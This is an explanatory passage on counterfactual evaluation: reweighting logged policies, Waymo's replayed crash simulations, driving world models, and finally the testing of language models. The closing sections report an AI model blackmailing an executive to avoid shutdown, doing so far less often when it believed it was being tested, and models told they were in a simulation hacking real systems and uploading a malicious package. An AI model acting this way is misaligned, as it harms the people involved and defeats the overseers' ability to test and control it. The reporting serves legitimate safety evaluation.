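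In three datasets, the best new policies scored 22 to 39 per cent higher than the old ones, as estimated by self-normalised weighting on student records set aside for testing. In the fourth, where the old software had given nearly everyone exercises of similar difficulty, the best new policy scored only 7 per cent higher.

That dataset also shows why it helps to compare several estimators. One policy chose the best difficulty according to a standard model of how students answer. Its estimated performance was 21 per cent better than the old policy's when calculated with that same model, but 16 per cent worse when calculated by weighting. The model fitted this dataset much less well than it fitted the other datasets, so the weighted estimate is probably closer to the truth.

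Even where the estimators agree, a higher score may not mean that students learn more. The points are for answering a hard exercise correctly at the time, which Girard and colleagues say isn't a direct measure of learning. They also estimated each student's ability from the student's whole record, including later answers, which real software wouldn't have when choosing an exercise. They recommend that tutoring systems deliberately vary the exercises they choose so that future records contain more to learn from.

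### Hidden causes and changing behaviour

When the logging policy's probabilities have to be estimated, unrecorded confounders can again bias the result. If the kidney-stone records had left out stone size, each treatment would have seemed to have a probability of one half for every patient. Weighting would then have reproduced the misleading success rates of 78 and 83 per cent. This couldn't happen in Bing's experiment, because a computer drew the thresholds at random from a known distribution.

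Doctors' decisions depend on many things that hospitals don't record. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of a patient, and recommends treating the output of most such AI systems as hypotheses. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. They suggest asking doctors whether anything important is missing.

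People may also change their behaviour in response to the new policy. The Bing estimates are for thresholds that change "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". But users who see too many irrelevant ads can learn to ignore all ads, and advertisers can change their bids. The successful check with lower thresholds doesn't address these reactions. Bottou and colleagues assigned pages to groups without regard to who was viewing them, so no user consistently saw the lower thresholds. They recommend also monitoring signs of satisfaction, such as how relevant human judges find the ads.

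The effect of medical advice depends on how doctors respond to it, but an estimate for the AI Clinician's policy assumes that they always follow its recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so if they had always agreed with the AI. It also separately counts the cases where physicians chose a treatment close to one the AI had mentioned. A hospital would need to know how its own doctors respond before it could predict how installing such a system would affect its patients.

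## Trying strategies in simulation and by replaying real events

Reweighting old records gives no information about actions that the old policy never took. A simulator can produce a result for any action, but the result is only as accurate as its model of the world. Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulators because the crashes they most want to prevent are rare. A fleet might have to drive more than 10 billion miles in the United States before its record showed whether it prevented fatal crashes.

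Some simulations invent their traffic from scratch. Others replay a real event with one thing changed, which takes four steps:

1. Reconstruct the event, including the road, where everyone was and how fast they were moving.
2. Replace one participant's policy, for example by putting self-driving software in the place of a human driver.
3. Run the simulation forward, so that the new policy acts on what it would have sensed at each moment.
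4. Compare the outcome with what really happened.

The first three steps correspond to abduction, action and prediction in Pearl's procedure. Some of the equations are laws of motion, which engineers know well, but they know much less about the rest, which describe how other people behave. If the software brakes where the human driver didn't, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted, so the simulator has to supply a reaction.

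Errors in these reactions grow quickly. Suppose the simulated driver in the car behind brakes too gently by 1 metre per second squared. After t seconds, that car's position is wrong by ½ × 1 × t² metres, which is half a metre after one second and 12.5 metres after five. By then, other simulated drivers may be reacting to the car's wrong position.

### What would have happened without the safety driver

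Waymo, a driverless taxi company, tested its cars around Phoenix, Arizona, usually with a trained employee behind the wheel who could take over at any time. This made testing safer but the crash record harder to interpret, because a takeover may prevent a crash the software would otherwise have had. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report simulations of what would have happened if the employee had not taken over.

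Each simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and uses the recorded sensor data. It runs the software version that was in the car that day, because Waymo had used these incidents to improve later versions. At first, other road users move as they did in reality. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, there is no contact.

An overlap can be a false alarm. In one example, the software slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The employee sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulation slows the Waymo car but keeps the car behind on its recorded path, the two will collide, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

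In such cases, Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how people react in an emergency. The model determines how long the other driver takes to respond and how hard they brake or swerve. Waymo fitted its models to data on real crashes and near-crashes, and uses different ones for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

Schwall and colleagues consider this feasible because the models have to cover only a few seconds. But people differ in how fast they react, and each model gives only one response to a given situation. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who reacts half a second later than the model travels another 10 metres before braking, which could turn a near miss into a crash. The paper describes the simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

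More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Over 6.1 million miles, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts of any severity, 18 real and 29 simulated. Counting only the real ones would have made the software look much safer, because five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

Fourteen of the 16 rear-end collisions were real, but only one of the 15 collisions with crossing or turning vehicles was. This is probably because an employee can brake for a car that pulls out in front but can do little about one approaching from behind.

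Some results depend on a guess about how a particular person would have reacted. One night, a car driving in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo vehicle. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stops and the other car hits it at 29 miles an hour. The researchers got this result by assuming that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but an alert driver might have swerved.

### Putting the software into fatal crashes

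None of those 47 contacts was likely to cause a severe injury, so they provide little evidence about fatal crashes. To study those, Waymo replayed crashes between human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, from 2008 to 2017 (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed.

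They replaced only drivers of cars and other light vehicles, not lorry drivers, motorcyclists, cyclists or pedestrians. They also excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, where the driverless service didn't operate, and places without a suitable map. This left 91 drivers in 72 crashes, whom they replaced one at a time. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move but weren't necessarily legally at fault, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it.

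The software obeys the speed limit, which complicates the replay. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 45 zone hits a car at a junction. If the software starts from the same place, 200 metres away, at 45 miles an hour, it reaches the junction three seconds later than the driver did, when the other car has probably gone. It would then avoid the crash without reacting to anything.

Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the timing so that the software's car would collide with the other car unless the software acted. The software's car started far enough away that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other car. The other driver took no evasive action in the simulation, even if the real one had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result, though the results barely differed.

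These choices generally make the test harder for the software, but they also change what it measures. If Waymo's software had been driving that day, arriving three seconds late would have counted as avoiding the crash. The adjusted replay instead tests how well the software handles a similar conflict.

In the initiator role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without any hard braking or swerving. It stopped at red lights, waited for a gap before turning and stayed in its lane. This result is unsurprising, because Waymo designed the software to follow the rules that many of these drivers had broken. The sample contains only crashes that people started, so the test can't reveal crashes that the software would start and a person wouldn't.

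In the responder role, the software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes, or 82 per cent. It avoided 20 of those without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Four other crashes still happened but were less severe. In each of these, another vehicle turned left across the software's path, and the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury. The reductions ranged from about a quarter (from 48 to 37 per cent) to more than nine-tenths (from 11 to 0.7 per cent).

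The last three crashes were unchanged. In each, another vehicle ran into the back of the car the software was driving. The software's car was waiting at a red light in one crash, had just started moving on green in another, and was travelling at a steady speed in the third. The software behaved much as the human drivers had, and there was little else it could have done.

With only 39 cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 82 per cent figure runs from about 67 to 91 per cent, even if every reconstruction is exact. The reconstructions probably contain errors, since most of the evidence came from police records. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the software's view. Scanlon and colleagues note that some crashes were borderline between a collision and a near miss.

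Waymo was testing its own product with its own simulator. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for, which reduces the risk that they favoured the software. But Waymo made the later choices, including how to adjust the timing.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Doing better than the drivers in fatal crashes may be easy, since some were probably distracted, drunk or tired. In a follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, a standard no real person meets all the time.

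The comparison covered 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes and left out those where another vehicle hit the car from behind. The software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the model driver, and did better in every case.

So the software reacted to emergencies slightly better than even an ideal human driver. A fully attentive human would also have achieved most of the software's improvement over the original drivers in these 16 conflicts. The model driver entered each conflict the same way as the software, so the comparison excludes any advantage from avoiding conflicts in the first place.

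### The predictions and the real record

Waymo now has far more real driving to compare with these simulations. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

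The second figure happens to match the 82 per cent from Chandler, but the two measure different things. The Chandler figure is the share of certain fatal crashes that the software avoided in the responder's role. The second figure, from real driving, compares rates of mostly minor injury crashes, including any that Waymo's cars started. Comparing results by type of crash is a better test.

| Type of crash | Avoided as responder in the Chandler simulations | Real injury crashes: Waymo, and expected for human drivers |
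|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 17 of 21 | 15 and 404 (96% fewer) |
| With pedestrians | 10 of 10 | 7 and 93 (93% fewer) |
| With cyclists | 3 of 3 | 9 and 65 (86% fewer) |
| Front-to-rear | 0 of 3 | 88 and 169 (48% fewer) |

The simulations correctly predicted where the software would help least. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Waymo still has far fewer of them than human drivers would be expected to have, which no one could have predicted from three fatal crashes. The correct prediction doesn't confirm the simulations' exact percentages, because the cars now drive in five metropolitan areas and the study used software from February 2021.

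*Rise of the machines*, an independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 2026, supports the general pattern. It covered crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

The results varied a lot between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. A good result from Chandler's roads may not carry over to another city. The IIHS also says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

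### Varying the crash and the other drivers

One way to deal with uncertain reconstructions is to test many versions of a crash. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used crashes from a Chinese database to create 60,480 versions of a rear-end conflict, varying the speeds of the two cars, the distance between them and how hard the front car brakes. Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, drove the rear car. Running every version takes a long time, so Zhou designed a search that concentrates on dangerous versions and found 84 per cent of them.

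The other car in these tests follows a set path and never reacts to Apollo. That assumption is reasonable for a car in front, whose driver may not be watching the car behind, but poor for many other crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared real crashes with those from two programs that generate dangerous traffic. In real crashes, drivers tend to brake harder as the collision approaches. In the generated ones, the other drivers mostly kept accelerating. A company that trained its software on such crashes might prepare it for drivers who are trying to hit it rather than for accidents.

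A program by Peng and colleagues takes the timing of reactions from real crashes and applies it to recordings of ordinary traffic. They used it to produce more than 4,000 simulated crashes and near-crashes. Five driving programs differed more clearly in these than in ordinary traffic.

A car can also run simulations while it drives. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020), a learned policy controls a car merging onto a motorway. Before the policy is allowed to act, a program simulates the next second several times. In each simulation, one nearby car brakes, accelerates or keeps a constant speed, regardless of what the other cars do. If too many of these simulations end in a collision, a simpler lane-following program drives instead.

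Even after long training, the learned policy crashed in 48 per cent of attempts. Checking it this way greatly reduced collisions, although those tests were also in a simulator. The check doesn't require predicting what other drivers will do, because the policy must handle several possibilities. However, one second is too short to reveal many dangers.

### World models

Engineers usually write the rules of a simulator by hand. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next. Given a few seconds of video from a car's camera and a path for the car to follow, it produces video of the drive along that path. Developers have presented such videos as counterfactuals, and Waymo has used its own world model to show a past drive along a different route.

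*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models usually skip abduction. Suppose a car pulls out of a side street during a recorded drive, and we ask what the camera would have shown if the car carrying it had accelerated a moment earlier. The other car would still have pulled out. But the world model is given only the video from before the change, when the other car was not yet visible, so it may generate a convincing video of an empty road.

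To measure this, Zhang and colleagues needed to know what would really have happened, which no recording of a real drive can show. They used CARLA, a conventional driving simulator that can run the same world again with a different action. Each of their 186 cases has three runs:

- The original drive, in which an event occurs, such as a car pulling out.
- The true counterfactual, in which the event occurs but the camera car accelerates, slows down or stops.
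- A run with the same changed driving, but without the event.

All three share the first 1.5 seconds, and the world model has to predict the next second. A separate network then measures how similar the prediction is to the second and third runs. With d as 1 minus the similarity between those two runs, the score is

(similarity to the true counterfactual − similarity to the run without the event + d) / 2d

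A score of 1 means the prediction matches the true counterfactual, and 0 means it matches the run without the event. For example, if d is 0.1 and the prediction's similarity is 0.92 to the true counterfactual and 0.96 to the run without the event, the score is (−0.04 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld. They also built a method that uses the rest of the original recording. It estimates how far away everything was, works out how the scene would have looked from the car's new position, and has the world model fill in the gaps. Each cell in the table gives two average scores because the researchers measured similarity with two different networks.

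| Method | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.31 and 0.24 |
| Recording moved to the new viewpoint, gaps filled from the prediction above | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.67 and 0.66 |
| Full method | 0.70 and 0.65 | 0.67 and 0.64 |

On its own, each model produced videos closer to a world where the event never happened. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the recorded images to the new viewpoint, and the final steps mainly made the pictures look better. The scores are therefore good evidence that a counterfactual needs the facts of the case, but weak evidence that the world models represent how one event leads to another.

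The score can also be high for the wrong event. When the researchers used images from a different case of the same type, the first similarity network still gave scores of 0.62 and 0.64, although those videos were much further from the truth by a separate measure. Neither world model had been trained on CARLA's graphics, so both might do better on video of real roads.

The benchmark covers only one second because the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Over a longer period, real road users would react to the change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down. Their method would still show the pedestrian walking, as in the recording.

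A world model that fails this test may still be useful for testing driving software. To find out whether the software can handle cars pulling out of side streets, a developer needs many realistic videos of that situation, but they don't have to show real events. An investigator who wants to know whether braking would have prevented a particular crash, however, needs the model to reproduce the car that was really there.

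### Replaying conversations

A developer can test an unreleased language model in much the same way, by replaying real conversations. The developer removes the old model's last reply from a conversation, has the new model write another and checks it for problems. OpenAI calls these tests production evaluations. For a single reply, this works better than replaying a drive, because everything before the reply is real and the developer doesn't have to guess how the user would react.

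The user's next recorded message may not fit the new model's reply. If the old model suggested a recipe and the user then asked about the oven temperature, that question makes no sense when the new model has asked about allergies instead. To continue the conversation, the developer needs a simulated user, usually another language model. Testing an agent that sends emails or edits files also requires a simulated workplace, where colleagues answer and files change in response to what the agent does.

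An agent may notice flaws in a simulated workplace, recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 manage the emails of an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

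This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The runs were grouped by the model's own statements, and something else in its reasoning could have affected both those statements and its behaviour. But the gap is large enough that a good result in an obviously artificial workplace is little reassurance. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem because they contain fewer signs of a test.

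### Simulations connected to the real world

A simulated car can't hit a real person, but an AI agent in a test may use the same commands and network connections as in real use. The network's configuration determines whether those commands reach a copy of a company's server or the real one.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases where testers gave Claude models hacking tasks and told them they were in a simulation, but the test systems were misconfigured and connected to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

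Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The model in the blackmail experiment behaved better when it said it was in a test, but in these cases being told that nothing was real may have made the models less careful.

Telling a model that its targets are simulated therefore doesn't make a test safe. The testers have to block every route to outside systems and check that the block works before the model starts. Within a properly isolated network, they could also include signs that a target is real and see whether the model stops.
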